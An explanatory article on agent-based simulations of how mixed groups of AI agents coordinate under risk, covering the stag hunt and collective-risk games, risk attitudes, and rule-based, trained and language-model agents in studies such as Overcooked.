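# Agent-based simulation of how mixed groups of AI agents coordinate under risk

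## Simulated agents, risk and the two games used to study them

An agent-based simulation is a computer model in which individual agents act by their own rules and the group outcome follows from their interactions. AI researchers use these models to study how groups of artificial agents behave when failing to coordinate leads to losses. The agents can be a few lines of hand-written rules, policies learned by trial and error, or language models that read the state of the game as text and reply with a move. Many of the groups are mixed, or heterogeneous, with members that differ in model, ability, information, goals or attitude to risk. The experimenter fixes a task, changes one condition, such as which agent fills one of the positions, and compares the results.

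Much of this work uses small games from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose payoff depends on what others decide. One recurring game is the stag hunt, in which players gain most by acting together but each has a safe solo option. Another is the collective-risk game, in which players contribute to a pool over several rounds and may lose everything they kept if the pool misses its target. Both games are simple enough to solve by hand, so a researcher watching an agent play can also work out what its best play would have been.

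### The parts of a simulation

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as an entity that selects actions according to a strategy. This definition is broader than the one now common in the software industry, where an agent is a large language model (LLM) equipped with tools. It includes even a simple rule like "contribute 2 units every round".

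The environment the agents act in consists of the rules, the current state of play, the payoffs, and the information each agent receives. A time step is one cycle in which the agents observe, act and see the state change. A run is one complete play from the starting state to the end. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026), six language-model agents play the collective-risk game. A time step is a round in which all six choose their contributions at the same time, and a run is ten rounds. Steps are much finer in the grid-based stag hunt described in *LLMs as Policy-Agnostic Teammates* (2025), where people steer one of the hunters. Each step is a single move to a neighbouring square, and play resets once both hunters have reached an animal.

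The information agents receive limits the strategies they can use. Huynh and colleagues show each agent what every other agent contributed in every earlier round, so an agent can single out a persistent free-rider and respond to that player. Willis and colleagues, in a different set of games, show agents only how many players cooperated in the previous round, so agents cannot use this strategy.

Chance also affects each run, through the agents' choices and any lottery in the rules, so researchers repeat each condition several times. Huynh and colleagues treat the whole game as their unit of analysis because the six agents in a run all react to the same history and so are not independent observations. They also report expected payoffs, the average a seat would earn over many draws of the same lottery, so that one lucky draw does not make a bad strategy look good.

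### How sensible choices add up to a bad result

Researchers simulate a whole group instead of testing its members one by one because the result for the group can differ from what any member intends. Willis and colleagues give the example of many AI assistants, each working for a different user, that share an online service with limited capacity. Each assistant serves its own user better by sending more requests. If too many do so, the service slows down for everyone, even though no assistant has malfunctioned and no user wanted a slow service.

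In one of the games, four loggers harvest a forest. The stock starts at 16 units, the most the land can hold. In each round, each logger takes either an eighth of the stock, a restrained harvest, or a quarter, an intensive one. What remains then regrows by a fixed formula. If all four hold back every round, they take 2 units each, and the remaining 8 regrow to 16 by the next round. Each logger collects 40 units over 20 rounds.

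If one logger takes the intensive harvest once, that logger gets 4 units instead of the 2 that restraint would have brought. The thinner forest reduces each of the four loggers' harvests by about 0.3 units in the next round, and by less after that as it recovers, so any one logger gains by doing this. But if all four do it in the first round, they empty the forest, even though none of them had that as a goal. Nothing is left to regrow, and each finishes with 4 units.

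The loggers' interests conflict because each gains when the others hold back. A group can also fail when its members want the same thing, simply because they doubt one another. Distinguishing the meanings of "risk" helps explain this second kind of failure.

### Outcome risk, strategic risk and risk attitude

Outcome risk is the chance, set by the task, that a loss occurs. If the rules include a lottery in which everyone loses their savings nine times out of ten, the outcome risk is 90%, whoever is playing. Strategic risk is the chance that an agent's effort is wasted because others do not do their part, so it depends on which other agents are in the group. Risk attitude is an agent's own willingness to give up average payoff to avoid a bad outcome, or to accept a lower average for a chance of a good one.

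These are easy to confuse because they can produce the same action. An agent that contributes nothing to a shared pool might consider the disaster unlikely, expect its partners to let it down, or be happy to gamble. Watching it play once doesn't reveal which explanation is right. The experimenter has to vary one quantity while holding the others fixed, and the two games are useful largely because they allow this. The stag hunt has no lottery, so an agent's only uncertainty is about what its partner will do. The collective-risk game has an explicit probability of disaster, which the experimenter can set anywhere from zero to certainty.

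### The stag hunt

An agent's best response is the strategy that earns it the most, given what the others do. In a Nash equilibrium, every agent is playing a best response to the others, so none can gain by changing its strategy alone. The outcome need not be good for any of them.

The story comes from Jean-Jacques Rousseau, as *Evolutionary game theory and population dynamics* recounts it. Two hunters can catch a stag if both stay at their posts. Either can desert and catch a hare alone. Let a hunter's share of the stag be worth 5, a hare 1, and an abandoned post 0:

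| A hunter's payoff | Partner goes for the stag | Partner goes for a hare |
|---|---|---|
| Goes for the stag | 5 | 0 |
| Goes for a hare | 1 | 1 |

A hunter's best response is to match the partner's choice. If the partner hunts the stag, doing the same yields 5 instead of 1, and if the partner hunts a hare, doing the same yields 1 instead of 0. So both hunting the stag is a Nash equilibrium, and so is both hunting hares, even though each hunter gets 4 units less in the second.

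If the partner joins the stag hunt with probability q, hunting the stag is worth 5q on average, while hunting the hare is worth 1 for certain. Hunting the stag is therefore the better choice when q is above 0.2. In a third equilibrium, each hunter picks the stag at random with probability 0.2, which leaves the other indifferent between stag and hare. *Symmetry warrants rational cooperation by co-action in Social Dilemmas* (2015) gives the general formula for this probability, P/(P + R − T), where R is the payoff for a joint stag hunt, P the payoff when both hunt hares, and T the payoff for taking a hare while the partner waits for the stag. With R = 5 and P = T = 1, the result is 1/5.

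The threshold of 0.2 is low because the hare is worth so little. The worked example in *Evolutionary game theory and population dynamics* keeps the stag worth 5 but makes the hare worth 3, which raises the threshold to 0.6. Game theorists call the stag equilibrium payoff-dominant because both players earn more there. They call the hare equilibrium risk-dominant if hunting hare is the better choice against a partner equally likely to hunt either animal, as it is when a hare is worth 3. In the simplest form of the game, a lone stag hunter gets nothing, and *Effects of sampling interaction partners and competitors in evolutionary games* (2018) shows that the hare equilibrium is then risk-dominant when a hare is worth more than half a stag.

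The threshold also matters when many agents meet in pairs and gradually switch to whichever option has been earning more. If the share who hunt the stag starts above the threshold, stag hunting earns more and spreads until everyone does it, but if the share starts below, stag hunting dies out. A small difference at the start can therefore lead two populations with identical rules to opposite outcomes. The starting point also matters for programs that learn by trial and error. *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* (2017) proves that the range of starting points that lead to stag hunting grows as the learners become more prosocial, meaning that they value the partner's reward as well as their own. At some degree of prosociality, one such learner is enough to lead the pair to hunt the stag.

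*Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting* (2021) varies strategic risk by changing only the payoff for hunting alone, while the joint hunt stays at 2 and the safe option at 1. A lone hunter loses 2 in the mildest setting, 6 in the middle one and 10 in the harshest. By the same arithmetic as before, hunting is worthwhile only if the partner turns up with a probability above 0.75, 0.875 and 0.92 respectively, so in the harshest setting a partner who turns up nine times in ten is not reliable enough.

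Group size has a similar effect. With the earlier payoffs of 5, 0 and 1, an agent might need five partners to all join it to catch the stag. If each joins independently with probability q, all five join with probability q⁵, and the stag has the higher expected payoff only if q⁵ is above 0.2. Each partner must then join with a probability above about 0.72. If each joins 70% of the time, all five join only 17% of the time, so the hare is the better choice. With ten partners, the required probability rises to about 0.85.

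That calculation assumes that the partners choose independently. If the five partners are copies of one program and always make the same choice, they all come or all stay away, and the threshold drops back to 0.2. In this respect, a group of copies can be safer to join than a mixed group whose members are individually just as reliable. Real copies fall somewhere between independence and perfect agreement, because a language model that samples its replies at random will not always make the same choice. The correlation between their choices therefore needs to be measured.

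### The collective-risk game

The stag hunt ends after one decision and involves no disaster. *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) introduced a longer game in which people face a possible catastrophe together and have to pay to avert it. Six players each receive 40 units, which were real euros in the original experiment. In each of ten rounds, every player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a common account, and then everyone sees what each player contributed. The target is 120 units, half of what the group starts with.

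If the account reaches 120 by the end, every player keeps whatever he or she did not contribute. If it falls short, a lottery decides. With probability p everyone loses all their savings, and otherwise everyone keeps them. Contributions are gone in either case. (The experimenters spent the money of successful groups on a newspaper advertisement about climate change.) Write x for what one player pays over the ten rounds. That player's average payoff is then

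- 40 − x if the group reaches the target,
- (1 − p)(40 − x) if it does not.

An equal split of the target is 20 units per player, or 2 in every round. Researchers usually call this the fair share.

Within a group, a player who pays less always does at least as well as one who pays more. Both face the same account and the same lottery, so their payoffs differ only because of what they put in. A player who pays 14 ends up 6 units ahead of one who pays 20 if the group succeeds, and 6(1 − p) units ahead on average if it fails. The game is a dilemma because the group may need everyone's money, but the member who pays least comes out ahead.

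### When a group can settle on the target

Huynh and colleagues prove for which values of p reaching the target is a Nash equilibrium. Their proof considers each possible size of the pool in turn, and assumes that p is below 1 and that players care only about their average payoff.

Suppose first that the pool ends above 120. All contributions are even numbers, so the total is at least 122, and some player could have contributed 2 less and still left the pool at 120 or more. That player has a reason to deviate, so this outcome is not an equilibrium.

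Suppose the pool ends below 120 and somebody has paid into it. That player's money bought nothing. By paying zero the player would have faced the same lottery with more to keep. So the only way to miss the target in equilibrium is for everyone to pay nothing. And this is indeed an equilibrium: a single player who breaks ranks can add at most 40 units, nowhere near 120, so the best response to five partners who pay nothing is to pay nothing too. It holds at every p below 1, even when disaster is nearly certain. (At p = 1 a group that misses the target loses everything whatever its members paid, so paying nothing does no harm, but neither do many other ways of failing.)

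That leaves a pool of exactly 120. Paying more is pointless. Paying less, by any amount, makes the group miss the target, and a player who is going to cause a miss may as well pay nothing and gamble with the full 40. The gamble is worth 40(1 − p) on average, and staying in is worth 40 − x. The player stays in as long as

40 − x ≥ 40 − 40p, which is the same as x ≤ 40p.

So nobody will pay more than 40p. Six players can then raise at most 240p, which covers the required 120 only if p is at least 1/2. If p is lower, any division of the 120 would require at least one player to pay more than 40p.

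At p = 1/2, every player's limit is 20, and the equal split is the only division that works. At p = 0.9, the limit is 36, and many divisions work. For example, three players could pay 36 each, a fourth 12, and the last two nothing, and none of the six would gain by changing their contribution alone. A higher risk therefore gives the group a stronger reason to succeed, but also more ways to disagree about who pays.

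Playing ten rounds instead of one does not change these totals. Huynh and colleagues show that fixed payment schedules can produce each of the same outcomes, and that no others are possible as long as the players do not choose their plans at random. They acknowledge that this result is limited, because a Nash equilibrium requires only that no player would gain by being the only one to change plans. It does not guarantee that a player would still want to follow the schedule after someone else had skipped a payment in round 6.

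Whether the group *should* reach the target is a separate question that also depends on whether p is above or below 1/2. The table gives average payoffs per player.

| Risk p | Nobody pays | All six pay 20 | Five pay 20, one pays 18 (payoff to each of the five) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 36 | 20 | 18 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 4 | 20 | 2 |

At a risk of 10%, members of a group that meets its target each end up with 16 units less than they would have on average if nobody had contributed, so a high success rate at low risk is no sign of good play. The last column shows the effect of a near miss. A group that collects 118 units gets no protection despite almost reaching the target, and its members would have been better off if nobody had contributed. Willis and colleagues observe the same effect in a simpler version of the game with yes-or-no contributions, where the group's total payoff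 is lowest when it is exactly one contributor short.

Strategic risk enters through that column. Suppose a player believes that the other five will deliver their combined 100 units with probability q, and that otherwise the group will fail whatever the player does. Contributing the fair share is worth 20 if the others deliver and 20(1 − p) if they do not. Contributing nothing is worth 40(1 − p) either way, because 100 units is not enough. The fair share is therefore the better choice when q is above (1 − p)/p. At p = 0.9 this threshold is 0.11, so even a fairly pessimistic player should contribute. At p = 0.7 it is 0.43, and at p = 0.5 the player would need to be certain of the others just to be indifferent. The comparison simplifies real play, in which players see every round and can stop contributing once the target is out of reach. It still shows that the higher the outcome risk, the less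 a player needs to trust the others in order to contribute.

### What risk aversion changes

All of this assumes a risk-neutral player, who values a 50% chance of 40 the same as a certain 20. Most people would take the certain 20. Economists represent this preference with a utility function, a formula for how much the player values each amount of money, and assume that the player maximises average utility instead of average money.

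With a square-root utility function, for example, 40 units are worth only about 1.4 times as much as 20. If a player's partners can be trusted to pay their fair shares, paying 20 leaves the player 20 units for certain, with utility √20. Paying nothing leaves 40 units with probability 1 − p and zero otherwise, with average utility (1 − p)√40. The two are equal when 1 − p = √20/√40, or about 0.71, so this player is indifferent at p ≈ 0.29, compared with 0.5 for the risk-neutral player. At a risk of 40%, it is therefore rational for the risk-neutral player to keep the money and for the risk-averse one to pay.

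More generally, if the player values w units at wᵃ, they are indifferent when p = 1 − 1/2ᵃ.

| Risk attitude | Value of w units | Point of indifference |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-seeking | w² | 0.75 |
| Risk-neutral | w | 0.50 |
| Risk-averse | √w | 0.29 |
| Strongly risk-averse | w to the power 0.15 | 0.10 |

For a player still more risk-averse than this, whose utility falls without limit as savings approach zero (logarithmic utility is the usual example), any positive risk justifies contributing the fair share. This makes it hard to infer motives from behaviour. A player who contributes 20 units at every risk from 10% to 90% may be ignoring the risk or may be very cautious. The exception is p = 0, where the choice is between a certain 20 and a certain 40, and no player who prefers more money to less will pick the 20. Huynh and colleagues include a zero-risk condition in their tests of language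 models for this reason.

The same square-root player should join a stag hunt with payoffs of 5, 0 and 1 only if the partner will join with a probability above 1/√5, or about 0.45, compared with 0.2 for a risk-neutral player. Risk aversion therefore makes a player less willing to hunt the stag, but more willing to contribute against a common disaster, provided the others can be relied on. A researcher who expects a "risk-averse" agent to be more cooperative, or less, has to specify the task.

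A group with mixed risk attitudes can reach a target that a uniformly risk-neutral group would give up on. When p = 0.4, six risk-neutral players will not reach the target of 120, because each will pay at most 16 (40 times 0.4). If square-root players replace three of them, each replacement will pay up to 25.6, or 24 in practice, since payments are even numbers. The group can then reach exactly 120, but only if the three risk-neutral players pay 16 each and the three square-root players pay 24 each. The more cautious square-root players therefore pay 50% more than the others for the same protection.

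Hagel, Abou Chakra and colleagues (2016), in *Which risk scenarios can drive the emergence of costly cooperation?*, extend this line of theory with players who care about how payoffs are distributed as well as about the average. In the 2008 design, the risk stays at p until the pool reaches 120 and then drops to zero, so a group that falls just short still faces the full risk. Hagel and colleagues also let the risk fall along any downward curve as contributions come in, and find that the shape of the curve can strongly affect whether a cooperative outcome is feasible. The risk from many real hazards presumably falls gradually, so a simulated group that misses the target by 2 units might have reduced its risk in a comparable real situation.

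### What the first human groups did

Milinski and colleagues ran the game with 30 groups of students, ten at each of three levels of risk. Five of the ten groups reached the target when the risk was 90%, one did at 50%, and none did at 10%.

The results agree with the theory, at least in direction. At 10% risk, a group of risk-neutral players has no reason to reach the target. At 50%, even players who trust one another completely have barely any reason to keep to the equal split, so it is not surprising that nine groups in ten failed. At 90%, half of the groups still failed, although success was worth five times as much as the outcome in a group where nobody paid, and a player needed only modest confidence in the others. The groups that failed had not given up. Abou Chakra and Traulsen (2012) note in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma* that contributions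 rose when the risk was high and that most groups missed the target by a small margin, which meant their players had paid nearly the full amount and still risked losing the rest of their money.

Ten groups per level is a small sample. Five successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 19% to 81%, and the 90% and 50% conditions differ by only four successful groups. The basic design has since become standard, however, and later experimenters often rerun the 90% condition as a baseline. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* does this before giving players unequal starting sums.

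A larger rerun helps to explain why groups with so much to lose still fall short. In *Climate extreme events and climate change are enforced by extortionate freeriders*, Milinski and Innocenti (2026) had 30 groups of Nottingham students play for pounds under the original rules at 90% risk. Two other conditions added losses during the game. Of the 180 players in the plain condition, 65 paid less than the fair share in total, and the other 115 paid at least that much. What players paid in the first round was a good guide to their final total (a rank correlation of 0.61). On average the groups were behind schedule until round 8, and whether they caught up depended on the fair players' willingness to cover the gap.

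Milinski and Innocenti call the 65 underpayers "extortioners" because, in their view, these players force the others to pay up or lose everything. The label is rather strong for a category that includes anyone who paid 18 units instead of 20. But groups with more underpayers did miss the target more often across the three conditions combined. In the plain condition alone, the trend could be chance. When four or five of the six members underpaid, the rest usually could not make up the difference. One group with four underpayers still reached the target because its other two members paid 28 and 40 units, the latter being a player's entire endowment.

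## How the agents are built and made to differ

Researchers can build an agent for the collective-risk game in three ways. They can write a rule, such as "contribute 2 units a round, or 4 if the pool is behind schedule". They can have a program play the game many thousands of times and adjust itself until its payoff stops rising. Or they can describe the game to a language model every round and ask it for a contribution. The method affects what an experimenter can vary and how many runs the budget allows, and each method can distort results in its own way, producing effects that come from how the agents were built rather than from the game.

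### Hand-written rules

A rule-based agent reads a few numbers from the state of the game and applies conditions the experimenter wrote beforehand. The adjustable numbers in those conditions are its parameters, which in the rule above are the normal payment, the catch-up payment and the definition of "behind schedule". Such agents take very little compute to run, so the experimenter can try many combinations of parameters, and anyone can see why an agent made a move by reading its rule.

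The drawback of written rules is that an agent has no sensible response to a situation their author did not foresee. The author's assumptions also directly affect the result. If the rule makes "generous" agents contribute more, it is unsurprising that generous groups reach the target. One way to learn something less obvious is to write rules for individuals, search for the groups that do best and worst under them, then check the pattern against data not used to write the rules.

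### A rule-based study of personality and uncertain tasks

Lim, Bentley and colleagues (2023), in *Kill chaos with kindness*, did this for a puzzle in psychology. Agreeableness, the tendency to be cooperative, considerate and trusting, is one of the five broad traits that psychologists use to describe personality. The other four have fairly consistent relationships with team performance, but for agreeableness, some earlier studies found a benefit and others found no effect.

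In the model, a team searches a square map for the best solution to a problem. Quality is highest at the centre and falls steadily with distance. An agent's position represents the solution it currently has in mind, and its velocity represents the direction and speed of its thinking. Each trait is a number from 0 to 1 that works as a probability, so an agent with an extraversion of 0.8 acts as an extravert in about 80% of time steps. The traits affect movement as follows:

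- Neuroticism: after repeated steps without improvement, the agent stops or lurches off in a random direction.
- Extraversion: the agent moves towards its neighbours' current positions. When it acts as an introvert, it moves towards the best point it has found itself.
- Openness: the agent looks further afield for better solutions.
- Agreeableness: the agent moves towards where its neighbours are heading.
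- Conscientiousness: when this is lacking, the agent sometimes stops working, and its movements contain random errors.

The agent averages the pulls that apply and changes its velocity accordingly. A run lasts 100 steps, and the team receives the score of its most successful member.

The program models task uncertainty by adding a random error of up to 0.2 in either direction to the solution quality an agent observes, on a scale where the best solution is worth 1. The map stays the same, but an agent can mistake a poor point for a good one. This differs from uncertainty about the outcome of a lottery at the end of the game or about one's partners, because it affects the accuracy of the agent's own information.

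To find the best and worst teams of four, Lim and colleagues used a genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on natural selection. Each team is described by 20 numbers, one for each of its four agents' five traits. The program starts with 30 random teams and scores each over 100 runs. It then breeds 30 new teams from the top five, with small random changes, and repeats the process for 100 generations. To find the worst teams, it breeds from the bottom five instead. The researchers ran 60 searches for each of four cases (best and worst teams, with and without noise), which took 318 hours of computing.

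With noise, the best teams were more agreeable than the worst ones. Without noise, the best teams were *less* agreeable than the worst ones. The rules suggest why. When an agent can see exactly how good each point is, following its neighbours only slows it down. When its perception is unreliable, following them helps to stop it from settling on a point that merely looked good. (The article's conclusion also reports that the worst teams were more agreeable with noise than without it, but its results show the opposite.)

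The researchers then studied 3,698 business students who had worked in 593 teams at London Business School over ten years. They classed coursework in subjects such as strategy and entrepreneurship as uncertain, and coursework in accounting, economics and finance as certain. In a regression that controlled for the other traits, admission test scores, work experience and team size, the coefficient for agreeableness was 0.31 on uncertain tasks (standard error 0.08). On certain tasks it was 0.04 (standard error 0.11), which is indistinguishable from zero.

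This supports half of the prediction. Agreeable teams did better on uncertain tasks, but the model also implied that agreeableness would be a handicap when tasks were certain, and the students' results show no sign of that. The effect is also modest. A team one standard deviation more agreeable than average scored about a sixth of a standard deviation higher on uncertain tasks. Treated as independent estimates, the coefficients for the two kinds of task differ by about two standard errors, which is suggestive but not strong evidence. The "uncertain" courses were also partly the ones where marks depend on the judgement of teaching staff, so marking might explain some of the difference. Still, the students' results did not influence the model's design, which makes this a much better test than most rule-based simulations get.

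### Policies trained by trial and error

Multi-agent reinforcement learning replaces the written rule with a neural network. The network receives the state of the game as an array of numbers and returns a probability for each possible action. After each batch of play, the training program raises the probability of actions that led to more reward than usual. The experimenter shapes the agents' behaviour by choosing the reward.

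Nearly all of the computation happens in training, before the experiment starts. In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) trained each agent for 3 billion steps. Their software runs up to 10 million steps a minute on a single graphics processor, so training one agent takes at least five hours. After training, choosing a move takes very little computation. Trained agents are weakest in situations that were rare during training, which in a cooperative task include working with partners that have different habits.

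The simplest way to train a team is self-play, in which copies of the same agent fill every seat. Jha and colleagues use a small game to show that agents trained this way can fail with partners from another training run. A red and a blue agent start on opposite sides of a grid and earn a reward by standing on different green squares, one at the top and one at the bottom. In one run, red might happen to go up and blue down. Neither can then gain by changing only its own choice, so further training strengthens the habit. Another run might settle on the reverse, which works equally well. If red from the first run is then paired with blue from the second, both go up and neither earns the reward.

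Competitive games counteract this because an opponent that gains by exploiting a fixed habit keeps pushing the learner into new situations, whereas a cooperative partner has no incentive to do so.

### What went wrong in Overcooked

Many researchers study this problem with a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup, put it on a plate and deliver it for a shared reward. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) introduced this version with five small kitchens. Its self-play agents did very well with copies of themselves but much worse with a human proxy, a network that imitates recorded human play. Agents trained with a separate imitation of human players did much better with the proxy. Their advantage was smaller when 60 people took the proxy's place. These agents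 did best in three of the five kitchens and roughly matched the best self-play method in the other two.

Carroll and colleagues described some of the failures they observed but called their interpretation speculative. In one kitchen, the self-play agent used only one of the two pots and waited while the person filled the other. In a ring-shaped kitchen, it expected people to walk around in a particular direction and kept colliding with them until the people gave way.

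They also considered a simpler explanation, though they thought it unlikely. Imitated humans behave more erratically than trained agents, so an agent that trains with them encounters a wider variety of situations, and this variety may be all that helps. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) found that a lack of such variety accounts for much of the problem. They trained ten agents separately and recorded the positions that arose when these agents played with one another. Each agent then continued to train only with itself, but started its games from the recorded positions. It could learn to cope with the positions that strangers create, but had no chance to agree on conventions with them.

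| Kitchen | Usual training: with itself | Usual training: with strangers | Varied starts: with itself | Varied starts: with strangers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

Gessler and colleagues describe the gap as nearly closed, which slightly overstates the result for Coordination Ring, where 71 points remain. But scores with new partners rose sharply in all three kitchens without any shared training. Many of the original failures apparently happened because agents had never learned what to do in an unfamiliar position, even when their plans were compatible with their partner's.

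In the other two kitchens, including the one with the neglected pot, separately trained agents had almost no trouble working together to begin with. Presumably they had all learned similar habits, so testing trained agents only with each other can miss a problem that a human partner would encounter immediately.

Private conventions matter more when agents have something to tell each other. In one kitchen of the new benchmark, only one cook can see which recipe to make. That cook can press a button that shows the recipe to both, for a small penalty. Agents that train together avoid the penalty by inventing their own signal, such as putting a certain ingredient on the counter, which strangers (agents trained separately) don't understand. The average score was 154 with the agent's own training partner and −55 with strangers, since wrong dishes lose points. Starting from varied positions raised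 the score with strangers only to −17.

### Training for unfamiliar partners

One remedy is to train an agent with varied partners. Fictitious co-play uses self-play agents, including copies saved early in training that still play badly. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) trains an agent with partners chosen for having different conventions. In Coordination Ring, the resulting agent was the only one in the study to score higher with people than an expert human partner did, although the evidence is weak (p = 0.045).

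A varied set of training partners can still be too narrow if they all maximise the same reward. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a kitchen where onion soup is the most efficient dish. Partners that maximise the reward will all make onion soup, so an agent trained with them ruins the soup of a person who prefers tomatoes.

Jha and colleagues varied the kitchens instead. Their agent trains only with itself, but in randomly generated kitchens, so a habit like "walk to the third square and press the button" is of little use. In tests with 80 people in two kitchens it had never seen, the agent did better than fictitious co-play. It scored lower than E3T, a method that adds randomness to the training partner and learns to predict its moves, but E3T had trained in the two test kitchens. In 100 new kitchens, both E3T and fictitious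 co-play scored zero.

Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, vary both the partners and the environments. They first train partners across many kitchens and save a copy of each one early, midway and late in its training. A new agent then learns to work with all of these copies and to predict what the kitchen will look like one step later, which requires it to anticipate its partner's moves. Each of the two stages takes about a day on powerful graphics processors.

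In tests with 73 people in two kitchens, this agent scored highest of the six methods compared, which did not include E3T. It also adjusted to its partner's skill. It dropped its onion in the nearest pot when its partner was well trained, but tended to use the onion to complete the soup in another pot when its partner was poorly trained, so that at least one soup got made.

### Language models prompted at every turn

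The experimenter does not need to train a language model. At each turn, a program sends the model a prompt with the rules, the payoffs, the history of play and a request for a move. The model generates its reply one small piece of text at a time, usually choosing each piece at random according to a set of probabilities, and the program extracts the move from the reply.

Agents that call a model during play need many calls. A ten-round collective-risk game with six agents takes 60, and the later calls are longer because they include more history. A hundred games at each of five risk levels would take 30,000 calls. Overcooked would need more calls per game, since a 200-step game with two such agents takes 400 if the program asks each agent for every move. One way to avoid these repeated calls is to have the model write its strategy once, as code.

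These agents also fail in distinctive ways. A reply may contain a move that the rules forbid, or no recognisable move, and the experimenter must then decide whether to ask again or count it as a contribution of zero. Small changes in the wording of the rules can change how the agents play. The model's training text may also have included the game, so good play could be partly recall. Renaming the game and changing the payoffs reduces this problem but does not rule it out.

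The model often generates a reason along with its move, but that reason may not describe what led to the move. Giving a reason still makes the model look easier to understand than a trained network.

### What can differ between agents

*Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sorts the differences between agents into five types. Agents can differ in what they observe, in how their own state changes when they act, in how their actions change everything else, in their reward, and in their policy, which turns observations into actions. *On Symmetry for Characterizing Agent Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a test for the second type, which puts two agents in corresponding situations, has every agent take corresponding actions, and checks whether the two have the same chance of ending up in each possible state.

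The robots in the simulated battles of *Evolution of Combined Arms Tactics in Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Teams* (Wilson, King and Peterson, 2021) differ in several of these ways. A table of numbers defines each robot's body. Scouts move at up to 25 metres a second and can detect enemies 150 metres away, but have no weapon. Artillery units have no sensor, but they can hit targets 200 metres away and move at up to 15 metres a second. Each robot also has four simple behaviours with weights, and it follows whichever applicable behaviour has the highest weight.

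A genetic algorithm chose both the bodies and the behaviours. When the task was to keep attackers out of a zone, the best defending teams consistently had one scout and four artillery units, although neither type can find and hit a target alone. Two artillery units with different behaviours still could not see, so the bodies in a team can limit it in ways that no change of strategy can fix.

Reward is easier to vary in isolation. In *Simulating Collaborative Learning Through Decision-Theoretic Agents*, Pynadath, Wang and Yang simulate a team trying to reach a flag that an enemy defends. The attacking agent chooses its moves by looking ahead, and its reward has two adjustable weights, one for getting closer to the flag and one for keeping away from the enemy. The team scored best when the attacker valued both. It also scored fairly well over a wide range of settings in which the attacker avoided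 the flag, because the attacker was rarely caught, though it rarely succeeded either. The settings in between gave worse results, so an attacker that adjusted its weights in small steps could get stuck avoiding the flag, with a respectable team score but almost no completed missions.

The table shows how experimenters can set each kind of difference in the three kinds of agent.

| Difference | Written rules | Trained policies | Language models |
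|---|---|---|---|
| Body or skill | Change speed, range or error rate | Change what actions do, or use a copy from earlier in training | Offer fewer moves or tools, or use a weaker model |
| Information | Add noise or remove an input | Hide part of the observation | Leave facts out of the prompt |
| Reward | Change the weights on goals | Train on a different reward | State different payoffs or goals |
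| Risk attitude | Pass payoffs through a utility curve | Train on a utility curve or on the worst outcomes | Describe the attitude in the prompt |
| Underlying model | Write a different rule | Change the training method or random seed | Use another developer's model or another version |

The last row needs the most care because replacing one language model with another can change an agent's skill, trust in partners and attitude to risk at once. If a mixed team then does badly, the experimenter can't tell which change was responsible. Changing one fact in the prompt of an otherwise identical agent gives a cleaner comparison.

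### Setting an agent's attitude to risk

*Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* does not include risk attitude as a separate type among its five types of heterogeneity. Two agents with identical rewards can weigh a bad outcome against a good one differently, but under the paper's definitions they would differ only in policy.

A utility curve, such as the square root used earlier for cautious players, works equally well in a written rule and in a training reward, and it still includes every possible outcome in the calculation.

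A worst-case training objective scores an agent only on its worst outcomes. A common choice is conditional value at risk, the average over the worst share of outcomes, where the experimenter chooses the share. For example, an agent might choose between a sure reward of 8 and a gamble that gives 10 with probability 0.9 and otherwise nothing. The gamble is worth 9 on average, so a risk-neutral agent prefers it. An agent scored only on the worst tenth of outcomes values the gamble at 0, because those outcomes are all zeros, and takes the sure 8.

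If the agent counts only the worst fifth of outcomes, half of them are zeros and half are tens, so it values the gamble at 5. For any share s of at least 0.1, the value is 10(s − 0.1)/s.

| Share of outcomes counted | Value of the gamble | Value of the sure option |
|---|---|---|
| All | 9 | 8 |
| Worst half | 8 | 8 |
| Worst fifth | 5 | 8 |
| Worst tenth | 0 | 8 |

The square-root agent would narrowly prefer this gamble, because 0.9 × √10 is about 2.85 and √8 is about 2.83. The two kinds of caution differ more sharply if the prize rises from 10 to 1,000. The square-root agent then finds the gamble far better than the sure 8, but the agent that counts only the worst tenth of outcomes still values it at nothing.

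The same calculation works for the collective-risk game, where an agent whose partners are certain to pay again chooses between a sure 20 units and a gamble on 40 or zero. An agent that counts only the worst share s of outcomes is indifferent when the risk of disaster is s/2. This threshold is the familiar 50% for a risk-neutral agent, but only 5% for one that counts the worst tenth. In the stag hunt with payoffs of 5, 0 and 1, the agent that counts the worst tenth would join only if the probability of its partner joining were above 0.92, compared with 0.2 for a risk-neutral agent.

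Training on such an objective is slower. In the simplest version, the program plays a batch of games, ranks them by payoff, learns only from the worst tenth and discards the rest. That tenth includes games with unlucky lottery draws and games in which the partners failed to do their part. The agent therefore becomes cautious about both bad luck and unreliable partners, and the experimenter cannot easily make it cautious about only one.

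A prompt such as "you are very cautious about losses" is quick to write, but unlike the exponent of a utility curve or the share of outcomes counted, it doesn't specify a numerical level of caution. The experimenter can measure its effect by offering the model a choice between the gamble above and a sure 1, then a sure 2 and so on, and noting where it switches to the sure amount. Researchers have also compared the choices models make under such prompts with the choices people make. A switching point measured on lotteries may not predict how the model behaves in a group game, because an instruction to be cautious could also make it less willing to rely on its partners.

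## Testing strategies in the collective-risk game

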